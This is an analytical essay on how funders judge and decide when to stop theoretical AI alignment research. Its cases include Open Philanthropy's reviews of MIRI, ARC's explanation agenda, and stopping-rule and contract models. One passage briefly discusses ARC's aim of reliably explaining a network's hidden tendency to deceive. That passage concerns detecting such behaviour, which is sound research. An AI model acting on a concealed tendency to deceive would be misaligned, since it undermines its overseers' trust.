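When no test can settle whether a theory is good, funders usually ask experts, but few people are experts in research that pays off only if alignment is hard. An outsider may need months to learn why the researchers chose their problems, and the people who already know are often their colleagues, former colleagues or long-standing critics. The best-documented attempt to address this problem is Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI. Based on this review, the foundation made a small grant, then a much larger one a year later after hearing one more opinion.

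### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI

Open Philanthropy had been talking to MIRI for years and still found its research hard to judge. MIRI sent the foundation five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. The foundation had asked for a selection that leaned towards work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid work that MIRI had written with Paul Christiano, who was then one of the foundation's technical advisers. Four of the five items dealt with logical uncertainty, and the other with programs that reason about programs like themselves.

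The four advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each paper and judged how far it advanced MIRI's own agenda and how much the risks from AI would fall with more work of this kind. Eight reviewers whom the foundation did not name, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, judged the papers as computer science. They considered whether the arguments held up, whether the results were new and how hard it would be for someone else to get them. Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers and the officials responsible for the grant then met for a day to compare impressions.

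The fifth item, a result called logical induction, had no outside reviewer. MIRI had not written it up and had asked the foundation to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the result, after seeing a presentation.

The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years by deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Developers have built the leading systems that way ever since. Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would be much faster.

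The foundation had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year, and said it could have made a case for any annual figure between zero and $1.5 million. Most of its reasons for the grant had little to do with MIRI's papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail when almost nobody else did, it had inspired other researchers, and its senior staff deserved something for the large amount of time they had spent on the review. The foundation said the figure did not mean that MIRI's research alone was worth as much as a strong academic's.

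One of its reasons did concern the research. Christiano had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. A funder can't conclude much from this correlation. Long study may reveal value that newcomers miss, but people who already find a subject promising are also more likely to study it for years.

Part of the dispute over relevance was about how hard alignment is. Soares wrote that he thought it was much harder than the advisers did to align smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how they reason. An adviser who thinks alignment is unlikely to be that hard will give a lower relevance rating to an agenda designed for the hard case, even if its theorems are exactly what that case would require.

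The foundation's form partly guarded against this by asking advisers whether the obstacle that worried MIRI was real, and then how much the paper would help if it was. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes four reviews by advisers. The two who reviewed the paper on self-referential programs doubted that the obstacle was real but thought the paper made headway against it. The other two reviewed papers on logical uncertainty and thought they would help little even if the obstacle was real, though one added that he or she had very possibly misjudged the result. So the low marks for relevance did not come only from optimism about alignment.

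### What Soares predicted

Before the reviews came in, the foundation's lead investigator asked Soares to forecast them. Soares gave probabilities for each paper and warned that he had not thought hard about them.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One reviewer, strongly favourable |
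| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviewers, neither impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviewers, both unfavourable |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Not published; very mixed, according to the foundation |

The biggest surprise was the paper on HOL, a logic that mathematicians use in software for checking proofs. The paper's outside reviewer called it an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

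Five outside reviews are public. If the HOL review counts as good, the two of *Inductive Coherence* as middling and the two of *Asymptotic Convergence* as bad, multiplying Soares's probabilities for those verdicts gives 0.44%. Giving the three verdicts equal probability for every review would have produced 0.41%. If the harsher review of *Inductive Coherence* counts as bad, Soares's figure falls to 0.15%. His forecasts were therefore not meaningfully better than equal odds, which require no knowledge of the papers, though five reviews are too few to say much about his skill.

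He was better at predicting reviewers' objections. He expected them to complain that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored the standard simplifications in online learning, the theory of predicting a sequence one item at a time, and they did. He also expected the advisers to be unsure why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, and one was "not entirely sure what obstacles MIRI has in mind".

He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. But one reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* listed several problems in the main proof and said that the proof could probably be repaired but that its validity could not be established as written. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted the missing steps.

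Soares also agreed with much of the criticism, including nearly all of the other review of the same paper. He thought neither that paper nor *Inductive Coherence* was particularly compelling alone. That paper gave a way to learn from observed patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in pi. *Inductive Coherence* gave a way to respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add up to at most 1. The interesting result for MIRI was that the simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible. Reviewers who read one paper each could not easily see this, although one adviser identified it as perhaps the more interesting finding.

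Open Philanthropy reported a stronger form of MIRI's general prediction, that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, probably whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that were exactly right, an unimpressed review would be equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio of 1), and the exercise would have been a waste of time.

Soares's percentages cannot show that MIRI was right, because he gave only one set. He believed MIRI was making progress, so his figures are roughly the chance of each verdict if that was true. A funder also needs a sceptic's figures for the case where MIRI wasn't making progress. For *Asymptotic Convergence*, a sceptic might have said 60% bad, 38% middling and 2% good. Two independent bad reviews would have multiplied the odds that the paper was real progress by (35/60)², or about a third, and lowered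 a 50% estimate to 25%. One good review would have multiplied the odds by four. Predicting bad reviews makes them weaker evidence only to the extent that the sceptic's prediction is close to the researcher's.

The prediction also means that the researcher can't use praise as evidence of good work. If reviewers are equally likely to be unimpressed by good and bad work, they are equally likely to be impressed by either. MIRI's supporters could not consistently dismiss the 2016 criticism on these grounds and then cite the 2017 praise. They could argue that the later reviewer knew more or had spent longer on the work, but they would have to show it.

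A funder can also test whether reviewers have misunderstood by asking them to restate the researchers' case. If the researchers accept the restatement, they can no longer blame a bad verdict on misunderstanding. The foundation asked the advisers to explain in their own words how MIRI thought its problem related to AI risk. One explained that studying agents that prove theorems about themselves might shed light on other kinds of agent. Soares called this account more or less consistent with his views, though he would have put the emphasis elsewhere. The same adviser was "really unexcited" about the paper as safety research.

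Misunderstanding was a real problem with Dewey for much of the process. When he wrote up what he had learned midway through, Soares found many places where Dewey had misunderstood him, and blamed himself for not asking for such a summary much earlier. Dewey was still unconvinced in 2017. Allowing for other alignment research that might do the job instead, he put the chance at about 10% that MIRI's theory, if researchers brought it to maturity, would significantly help anyone build aligned AI. He thought the small number of advocates among AI researchers was evidence against the work, because the reviewers had generally described its purpose accurately.

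Dewey also gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication. A small number of philosophers who had examined the decision theory closely vouched for it, but he knew of no comparable group for the research on reasoning.

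### Logical induction and the second grant

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as a price in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day a reliable process proves a few more theorems, and traders buy and sell at that day's prices. A trader can be any strategy that a program can compute reasonably fast. The prices meet the paper's standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents for one distant digit after another. If the digits look random to anyone who can't compute them, a trader could sell a share each time, pay out $1 about once in ten sales and gain 10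 cents per sale on average. Prices that meet the standard must therefore settle near 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such prices. It simulates the traders and each day sets prices at which they can't profit as a group. In the limit its probabilities agree with the rules of logic, and it assigns high probability to many provable statements long before it finds their proofs. But it is far too slow to run in practice, and the theorems don't show how long the prices take to settle. An adviser had objected in 2016 that *Inductive Coherence* describes what a system will eventually do and says little about one that thinks for a while and then acts. The same objection applies to logical induction.

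When MIRI (2016) announced the first grant, it called the reviews generally negative but said the two criticised papers had led directly to logical induction and so were steps in the right direction. A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the first grant and close to the sum Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016.

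The foundation gave two reasons for moving sooner than it had planned. It had made other grants for AI safety in the meantime, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The field in general and at least one of the foundation's close advisers considered this researcher outstanding. The foundation had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it was now more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

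The weight one such review deserves depends on how many people the foundation had already asked. Suppose that a qualified researcher has a 10% chance of being excited if the agenda is sound and a 3% chance if it isn't (both figures are invented), and that a funder starts with a 10% estimate that it is sound.

| Qualified researchers who looked | Likelihood ratio if exactly one is excited | New estimate |
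|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 22% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 8% |

If 20 researchers count, one enthusiast is slight evidence against the agenda, because we would expect a sound agenda to have two. The foundation did not say how many it had consulted. If its four advisers are the only other people who count, the enthusiast is one of five, and the estimated value of the agenda slightly more than doubles. A larger grant was defensible on those figures.

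The foundation had written in 2016 that, to renew the grant after two years, it would probably need a stronger case for the relevance of MIRI's research, impressive results from a newer agenda on machine learning, or some other benefit. It instead received an opinion on logical induction, which it said had eased its difficulty in judging technical quality. One outstanding researcher can resolve most of the doubt about whether a theorem is deep, but that person's view on whether the theorem will help align a real system is one more opinion on a question that had already divided well-informed people.

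A critic of MIRI had bet $1,000 at even odds that the foundation's next assessment would not be more favourable. He lost when the foundation made the second grant, paid up, and concluded that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. But the bet was about the funder's opinion, and such a bet is easier to settle than one about the research.

### Which questions reviewers can answer

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. The essay is mainly about whether people could trust AI systems to do alignment research, but the division applies equally to research by humans. In "number-go-up" work, people check whether a measurement has improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well run, whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, reviewers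 can't rely mainly on experiments or formal checks, and have to evaluate the work by "just thinking about it". Carlsmith gives philosophy and futurism as examples, and thinks that people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in them.

A single agenda contains questions of all these kinds.

| Question | How people can check it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given estimator beat sampling on random networks? | A score | Contest entrants had a public ranking within weeks |
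| Is the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* correct? | Formal checking | A reviewer found gaps and MIRI filled them |
| How hard was the paper's result to get? | Specialists' judgement | One said a day or two, the other a couple of weeks |
| Would a theory of logical uncertainty help to align real systems? | Argument | MIRI and most of the advisers still disagreed after a long review |

The two reviewers who judged difficulty were both roughly right. Soares later wrote that MIRI had finished the proof in less than a week, and he agreed that it was technically unimpressive. He thought the achievement was that Garrabrant noticed which two abilities the existing theory lacked, and he pointed out that reviewers find it much harder to judge the difficulty of an insight than of a proof.

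An agenda's soundness depends heavily on the conceptual questions, where reviewers are least reliable. MIRI's and ARC's theorems could all be correct, new and difficult without helping anyone. Soares said that choosing which problems to pursue is very much a matter of mathematical intuition, and that he found the reasons behind such intuitions really difficult to convey. A funder should therefore keep a professor's mark for a proof separate from an adviser's mark for relevance. It can send each claim to someone able to check it, and it needs wide error bars on the conceptual ones, however eminent the reviewer.

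When reviewers can't judge the work itself, they can judge the people and methods that produced it. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation. His example is a string theory textbook, which a reader might trust because of the professors' reputation and the peer review. Open Philanthropy relied on such evidence in 2017, when it cited MIRI's thoughtfulness, shared values, distinctive perspective and history in the field. This is reasonable evidence about people, but a team can be just as thoughtful after missing every milestone. A funder who relies on it too heavily will therefore barely change their estimate when the team fails.

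### How accurate reviewers are in ordinary science

Reviewers' scores are a rough guide, even in fields with many qualified reviewers. In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 research grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2008. After controlling for applicants' track records and institutions, they found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. Reviewers therefore knew something about the proposals that was not in the applicants' records.

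Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed part of the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores in the best fifth, since those are the ones that compete for money. Within that group, the scores did little to separate more productive projects from less productive ones. Both findings can be true, because a panel may spot weak proposals but be unable to rank the good ones.

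Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the first stage of NIH peer review with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than their ratings of different applications. All 25 applications had been funded, so their range of quality was narrow, which made this a hard test of agreement. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, found a similar problem in 2021 when they sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of the submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

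A funder can reduce random error by averaging the scores of more reviewers. If real differences between proposals account for a fifth of the variation in single reviewers' scores, they account for a third of the variation in averages of two scores and two-thirds in averages of eight. MIRI's papers had one or two outside reviewers each. But all four outside reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were unimpressed, as were the two advisers whose reviews of those papers are public, so chance is unlikely to explain those verdicts. Chance is harder to rule out for *Optimal Predictors*, the third paper on logical uncertainty, which got very mixed reviews.

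Extra reviewers do not remove a bias that they share. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues describe an experiment at a medical school in which 142 researchers each scored 15 of 150 research proposals, assigned at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. *Asymptotic Convergence*, an unusual paper that went to people who knew online learning, was exposed to both effects and did worst, which fits the pattern, but the paper was also weak by Soares's own account.

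The experiment did not show whether the novel proposals deserved their low scores. Novel work may well fail more often, but that matters much less to a funder paying for a small chance of a very large benefit than to one who wants every project to produce something.

Discussion among reviewers can introduce bias. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Jacqueline Lane and colleagues showed 369 reviewers of 97 projects scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. The reviewers lowered their own scores after seeing harsher ones by more than they raised them after seeing kinder ones. Open Philanthropy collected written reviews before its day-long meeting, which limits the problem. Discussion sometimes helped MIRI. After one discussion, an adviser added a passage to a review explaining a use for logical uncertainty that the adviser had not appreciated before. A funder can get the benefit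 without the bias by recording each reviewer's estimate before the meeting and asking for a written reason for any change.

These studies are weaker evidence about hard-world agendas than about ordinary science, because Li and Agha, like Fang and colleagues, measured success by publications, citations and patents, which depend largely on whether other scientists like the work. The advisers' doubts about MIRI are the kind of judgement that predicts citations, but nobody can yet measure whether such judgements also predict which theories will matter in a hard world.

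### A critic from inside

People who have worked on an agenda know what it is for. The most useful example is the theorist who left ARC in January 2025 and gave its ambitious plan a probability of about zero. Soon after joining, he volunteered to explain ARC's plans to the public. He worked on drafts for more than a year but never produced a version that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, the two people with the fullest picture of the plans. He published his account after leaving, with ARC's support and a warning that it probably contained serious misrepresentations.

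He had worked there full-time for 15 months, while Dewey's 100 hours come to two and a half working weeks. If ARC is typical of such agendas, most outside reviews are too short for the reviewer to understand the plan, let alone find a flaw in it.

The theorist's most general objection concerned what he called capacity allocation. At the time, ARC imagined an algorithm that would build an explanation of a network piece by piece with limited computation, guided by a score for the explanation's quality. A large network does many things that need no explanation. The score would have to keep the algorithm from spending its computation on these and ensure that it explained any tendency to deceive, even though such a tendency might hardly affect the network's performance. He thought that explaining anything interesting required solving this problem, and that nobody knew how to solve it.

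A defender of the plan replied that ordinary training already solves a problem like this. A network has too few weights to memorise that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so it learns something more general about falling objects, but it does memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". Training chooses between generalising and memorising as it improves the score, without anyone programming the choice. An algorithm for finding explanations might make the same choices by a similar process. The theorist accepted that training works this way but did not think this answered his objection, because training rewards whatever helps performance, whereas ARC needs the algorithm to explain deception reliably whether or not doing so helps.

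Christiano answered in 2026 that the problem had largely gone away because ARC no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain. It hopes instead to build up advice during training that would explain the network as a whole. An estimator would combine this advice with however much computing power the user has available to answer typical questions about the network. The explanation would leave out the countless unimportant details, which the estimator would deal with as it spent more time on each question. A user who picked out a very specific question might have to supply extra advice, in proportion to the question's length.

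He accepted that ARC still has an allocation problem, which is deciding which facts about the outside world to learn from data. He would have ARC learn roughly the facts that the network itself learns. He did not think these could include a fact such as "this model always behaves nicely", because it is about as complicated as the model, and a method that prefers simple facts would not adopt it. ARC has not tested this. He also agreed with the theorist that ARC's methods do not guarantee that an AI built by another AI will be safe.

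Christiano acknowledged that these changes make the agenda look more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps, so a funder can't treat his answer as a refutation of the theorist. But it replaces an objection that only a handful of people could weigh with a question that many more could check. That question is whether ARC can fully explain trained networks with more than 32 weights, the most it has managed so far.

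The theorist replied that he no longer followed the work closely enough to engage with the answer, so the best-informed critic of the 2025 plan has not judged the 2026 one. Insiders are also a biased sample, since people who stop believing in an agenda tend to leave. A funder could deal with both problems by asking every researcher for a probability of success while they are still on the team, and by paying those who leave to follow the work for another year and record which of their objections the team has answered.

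## When to stop

A theoretical agenda rarely fails at a clear moment. The researchers prove some things, the main question stays open, and every year the funder has to decide whether to pay for another. Renewing is the easy choice, because a funder who stops has to give a reason. Even professional investors find it hard to stop. *Throwing Good Money after Bad?* (Guler, 2007) found that venture capitalists became less likely to drop a company the more rounds of finance they had already given it, and attributed this partly to politics inside their firms.

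A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, for ending funding or work. A funder can derive one from the estimates they already need to value an agenda, plus a guess at how fast the work should progress.

### The value of one more year

Economists often model the decision to stop by assuming that an agenda is either sound or unsound, and that nobody knows which. In the model, an unsound agenda never succeeds, while success on a sound one arrives at a constant rate of λ a year, so λ = 0.5 means an average wait of two years.

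A sound agenda goes t years without success with probability e^(−λt), and an unsound one is certain to. By Bayes' rule,

odds after t quiet years = odds at the start × e^(−λt)

Let p be the probability that the agenda is sound if alignment is hard. With λ at 0.5, each quiet year multiplies the odds that it is sound by 0.61. A funder who starts with p at 10% would be at 6.3% after one quiet year, 3.9% after two and 2.4% after three.

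While p has a given value, the work earns an expected benefit of P(hard) × p × λ × B a year, where B is now the dollar value of success in a hard world. As long as nothing happens, p only falls, so if the work isn't worth its cost now, it won't be later either. The funder should stop when

P(hard) × p × λ × B = yearly cost

Suppose a team costs $5 million a year, p starts at 10%, λ is 0.5 and B is $1 billion. The table gives the expected benefit of continuing, in millions of dollars a year, for three values of P(hard).

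| Quiet years so far | p | P(hard) = 12.5% | P(hard) = 25% | P(hard) = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.3 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 6.3% | 3.9 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 2.5 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

The funder stops when the figure drops to 5. If P(hard) is 25%, that happens when p reaches 4%. By then the odds have fallen from 1:9 to 1:24, a factor of 2.67, which takes ln(2.67)/0.5, or about two years. If P(hard) is 50%, the funder stops after 3.4 years, and if it is 12.5%, after six months.

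These figures hold P(hard) fixed, which is right if a quiet year is as likely in an easy world as in a hard one. If outside evidence changes P(hard), the funder should recalculate. For example, a funder who had just stopped at two years and then raised P(hard) from 25% to 50% would have a reason to fund about 17 more months.

With P(hard) at 25%, a sound agenda has only a 62.5% chance of succeeding within the two years, so a funder who follows the rule will abandon more than a third of sound agendas. Waiting longer would save some of them, but the cost would exceed the expected benefit. If the grant ends on success, two years of funding cost $9.5 million on average for an expected benefit of $15.6 million, while a five-year commitment costs $23.4 million on average for an expected benefit of $22.9 million.

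The stopping date is not very sensitive to the stakes, because p falls exponentially. If B were $1 trillion instead of $1 billion, the funder would stop after 16 years instead of two. So people who disagree about the stakes by a factor of a thousand can still agree that an agenda with a 10% chance and an expected wait of two years should not run for 20 years.

Good news extends the grant in a way that a funder can calculate:

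extra years = ln(likelihood ratio) / λ

Publishing a paper, with the earlier illustrative ratio of 1.125, would give a team less than three more months. Beating the best existing method on trained networks, with a ratio of 10, would give it 4.6 more years.

The rate λ is the hardest figure to estimate, and researchers have an incentive to lower their estimate after a quiet year. If they say that work like theirs takes ten years on average, λ is 0.1, and a quiet year multiplies the odds by 0.90 instead of 0.61. But a lower λ also reduces the agenda's expected value each year. With P(hard) at 25%, the agenda starts out worth $2.5 million a year, half of what it costs, so the funder should never have begun. If B were $5 billion, the agenda would be worth starting, and the funder would stop after 9.8 quiet years. A team can reasonably ask for that much patience if it states the low rate before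 the grant starts, when doing so still weakens its application.

### Work that finishes too late

The model above sets no limit on how long a sound agenda can take. With λ at 0.5, a sound agenda has an 8% chance of needing more than five years. Alignment theory that arrives after AI systems have become superhuman is worth nothing, so a funder has to add a deadline to the model, unless their estimate of p already accounts for the chance that the theory arrives too late.

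The theory has to be finished some time before powerful AI arrives, because developers need time to turn it into a training method. Suppose powerful AI has a constant chance of arriving, with an average wait of five years, and developers need three years after the theory is finished. Only 55% of successes would then come early enough to use. In the example with P(hard) at 25%, the funder should therefore stop when p falls to 7.3% instead of 4%, which would happen after eight months instead of two years.

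AI systems that are good at mathematics change the calculation in the other direction, because they may raise λ. Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and in 2026 ARC was hiring someone to lead that effort. If new tools tripled λ to 1.5 after two quiet years, further work would initially be worth $14.7 million a year, and a funder who had stopped should start again. But the funder should also lose faith faster, because a quiet year would now multiply the odds by 0.22, so the second attempt should last about nine months.

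Three things could cancel the gain. The tools may be expensive, and if they triple the yearly cost as well as λ, the stopping point doesn't move. The team may lack the right question rather than proofs, and a machine that proves what people ask it to prove helps less with that. Most of ARC's 2026 list of ingredients reads as if the right question is what's missing. The same progress in AI may also bring the deadline forward. A sound agenda with λ at 0.5 and six years left has the same 95% chance of finishing in time as one with λ at 1.5 and two years left.

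### What the researchers know and the funder doesn't

The funder in this model sees everything that matters. But in practice the researchers know more than the funder about how the work is going, and they usually want to continue. Economists who study contracts have worked out what a funder should do about each of these problems.

*The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) uses nearly the same model of learning by waiting, but the money goes to an entrepreneur who can secretly spend it on something else. If the entrepreneur does so for a year, the project cannot succeed that year. The investor sees a year without success and becomes more pessimistic, while the entrepreneur knows that nobody tried and is as optimistic as before.

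To get the entrepreneur to use the money properly, the investor has to promise a share of the success. An earlier end date reduces the share needed, because an entrepreneur who succeeds gives up whatever funding remained. Bergemann and Hege found that funding in their model always stops earlier than it would if the investor could see and control everything. They were also surprised to find that an investor who can't observe how the entrepreneur spends the money may do better than one who can. An investor who can observe the spending is tempted to renegotiate and continue funding, so it is harder for them to commit to stopping.

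Alignment theorists are not much like this entrepreneur. Most of them would be delighted to finish, and would easily find new funding if they did. But researchers still tend to be more optimistic about their own ideas than their funders are, because the pessimists have left. Researchers can also drift towards by-products that are easier to publish, so a funder should at least ask how much of the year went into the main line. If half of it did, p in the example should fall from 10% to 8.0%, not to 6.3%. Foundation staff who have spent a hundred hours with a team understand it best, but someone else should probably decide whether the agreed condition for stopping has been met.

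Brett Green and Curtis Taylor's *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (2016) deals with the second problem. It models a project that needs two breakthroughs in sequence, where only the researcher can see the first, so the funder can't check a report of it. In this model, the best contract guarantees funding until a set date. A researcher who reports the first breakthrough by then gets a short, firm deadline for finishing the project. One who doesn't goes on probation, and the funder may end the project at any moment, with a constant probability, until the researcher reports progress.

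The short deadline gives researchers a reason to report honestly. If each breakthrough takes a year on average, a researcher who has the first one has a 63% chance of getting the second within a year. A researcher who is bluffing needs both within the year and has only a 26% chance, so bluffing mostly makes the project end sooner. A researcher who has made progress has good reason to report it and get off probation.

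Few funders would end people's jobs at random, but they could shrink the grant every quarter to much the same effect. The other half of the contract is easier to use. When a team reports that the conceptual part is mostly done and that applying it remains, the funder can ask for a date by which the application will work. Green and Taylor assume that the project is feasible. If it may not be, a missed date is also some evidence that it isn't.

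### Evidence for stopping early and for patience

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, is the best-known public funder that stops projects early. Its programme directors agree technical milestones with each team, review progress every quarter and can change or end a project midway. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney (2020) studied the agency's internal records in *Know When to Fold 'Em* and found that directors often revised milestones, budgets and end dates, and that projects that fell behind were more likely to lose time or money.

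The ARPA-E study shows that a public agency can fund risky research and still stop it. But the study only describes the practice, so we can't tell from it whether the directors stopped the right projects. To find out, ARPA-E would have had to keep funding a random sample of the projects it wanted to end and see what became of them.

The evidence about results is also mixed. Goldstein, Claudia Doblinger and colleagues (2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and with similar clean-energy firms. ARPA-E's start-ups patented more than every comparison group, but they did no better as businesses than the similar firms. The agency's choice of firms or its money, rather than its milestones, could explain even the extra patents.

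The case for patience has better data. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding life-science research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, appoints scientists for five years at a time, lets them change projects freely and is lenient at the first review. It gives those it drops two more years of declining support. NIH grants are typically shorter and fund a particular project, and their renewal depends on results.

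The researchers compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH money. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the institute's scientists before the appointments. They estimated that an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most cited 1% by 96%. The institute's scientists also published 35% more flops, papers that attracted fewer citations than their least-cited earlier work.

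One would expect people who take bigger risks to have both more hits and more flops. But the institute picks scientists it believes are about to do something important, and weighting can't correct for anything it knew that the researchers didn't. It also gives more money than the NIH, which may explain some of the gain.

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants ran a simulated lemonade stand. They could adjust a reasonable strategy or explore different ones in search of something better. The threat of early termination made them explore less, but promising a payment on termination reduced this effect.

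These findings conflict less than they seem to, because ARPA-E ends funding for projects and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute ends funding for researchers. The institute does this gradually and lets researchers drop failing projects themselves. A funder of alignment theory could end an agenda on a strict date and still pay its researchers for another year or two while they look for something better. This would matter in a field with a handful of people per agenda, because researchers who expect to lose their jobs if their theory is dropped have a strong reason to defend it.

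The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's patient approach to funding is harder to follow in alignment than in biology, because time may be short. The institute gave its scientists at least five years, and usually more, for risky work to succeed. A funder who expects powerful AI within five years can't offer that much time. The institute also chose scientists with several years of strong published work, which a funder of a young theoretical field usually can't do.

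### MIRI's decisions in 2020 and 2024

MIRI twice ended a large line of research, neither time because it had run out of money. In December 2020, when Soares wrote that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year (MIRI, 2020). It had received about $6.4 million by then and decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser.

On the illustrative figures above, a funder certain that alignment is hard would wait 4.8 years before stopping. MIRI's leaders were close to certain, and they stopped after three to four. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought they might rescue the project by correcting mistakes in their approach. But besides the deadline, the leaders' reason for stopping was that a rescue would take time away from looking for a better plan. A simple sum of dollars leaves out that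 loss, so for an organisation with more money than good researchers, the yearly cost in the stopping rule should be the value of the best other thing those researchers could do.

Under Green and Taylor's contract, MIRI's 2019 report of steady progress would have triggered a short deadline for producing something concrete. MIRI seems to have set itself roughly such a deadline, since it gave up on the work a year later. But it had not said publicly in advance what would make it stop, and because most of the work was secret, nobody outside MIRI could have judged in 2019 whether the report was accurate.

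A funder can't learn why an agenda stalled from a rule that counts only years without visible progress. Poor execution, a hard domain and a flawed theory, the three causes Soares couldn't decide between, all look the same to an outsider.

Researchers could plan tests to help them decide when to stop. They might write down a small case in which the theory has to give a particular answer, so that a wrong answer would reveal a flaw. They might also pay a second team to attempt one component independently, to see whether it gets further. MIRI instead split up its staff, with some leaving, some trying to rescue the 2017 work and others turning to new experiments. None of this produced a direction that MIRI's leaders wanted to make their top priority, and by the beginning of 2024 they had turned to policy and communications.

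MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the second stop. The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of that month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group with MIRI handling only its money, but decided against both. MIRI (2024) expected to hold $16 million in reserves at the end of that year, enough for just over two years.

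MIRI praised the researchers for "stellar work" and for a real attempt at one of the most crucial challenges facing humanity, and did not accuse them of missing a target. Its leaders had lowered their estimate of the time left more than their estimate that the ideas were right. A team can do little to prevent a stop of this kind, and a good year would not necessarily have saved this one. A funder who may stop for this reason should tell researchers in advance which forecasts or events would shorten the deadline.

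Among the objections to the decision, one commenter argued that MIRI now wanted governments to halt AI development, and that the point of a halt is to use the extra time, so it made little sense to drop research on problems that someone would have to solve during it. The argument has some force. If agent foundations needs a century on average, as Soares once estimated for theorists of this sort, its chance of success would be about 5% in five years and 26% in thirty. A MIRI staff member answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to projects that would be useful only with a pause. He said its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he thought it was good that the work existed.

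Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision. He thought the research might be critical, and wanted people ready to use a period when AI systems could help with it. Keeping people ready is the strongest reason not to stop a quiet agenda completely, because a theory team that has scattered can't use a sudden rise in λ. He dropped the letter after talking to the team and concluding that they would be better off in their own institution, where they could raise money and set their own agendas, than in one that had lost hope in their work. By then he was helping them find a legal home, though they had not yet agreed on a leadership structure or a common agenda.

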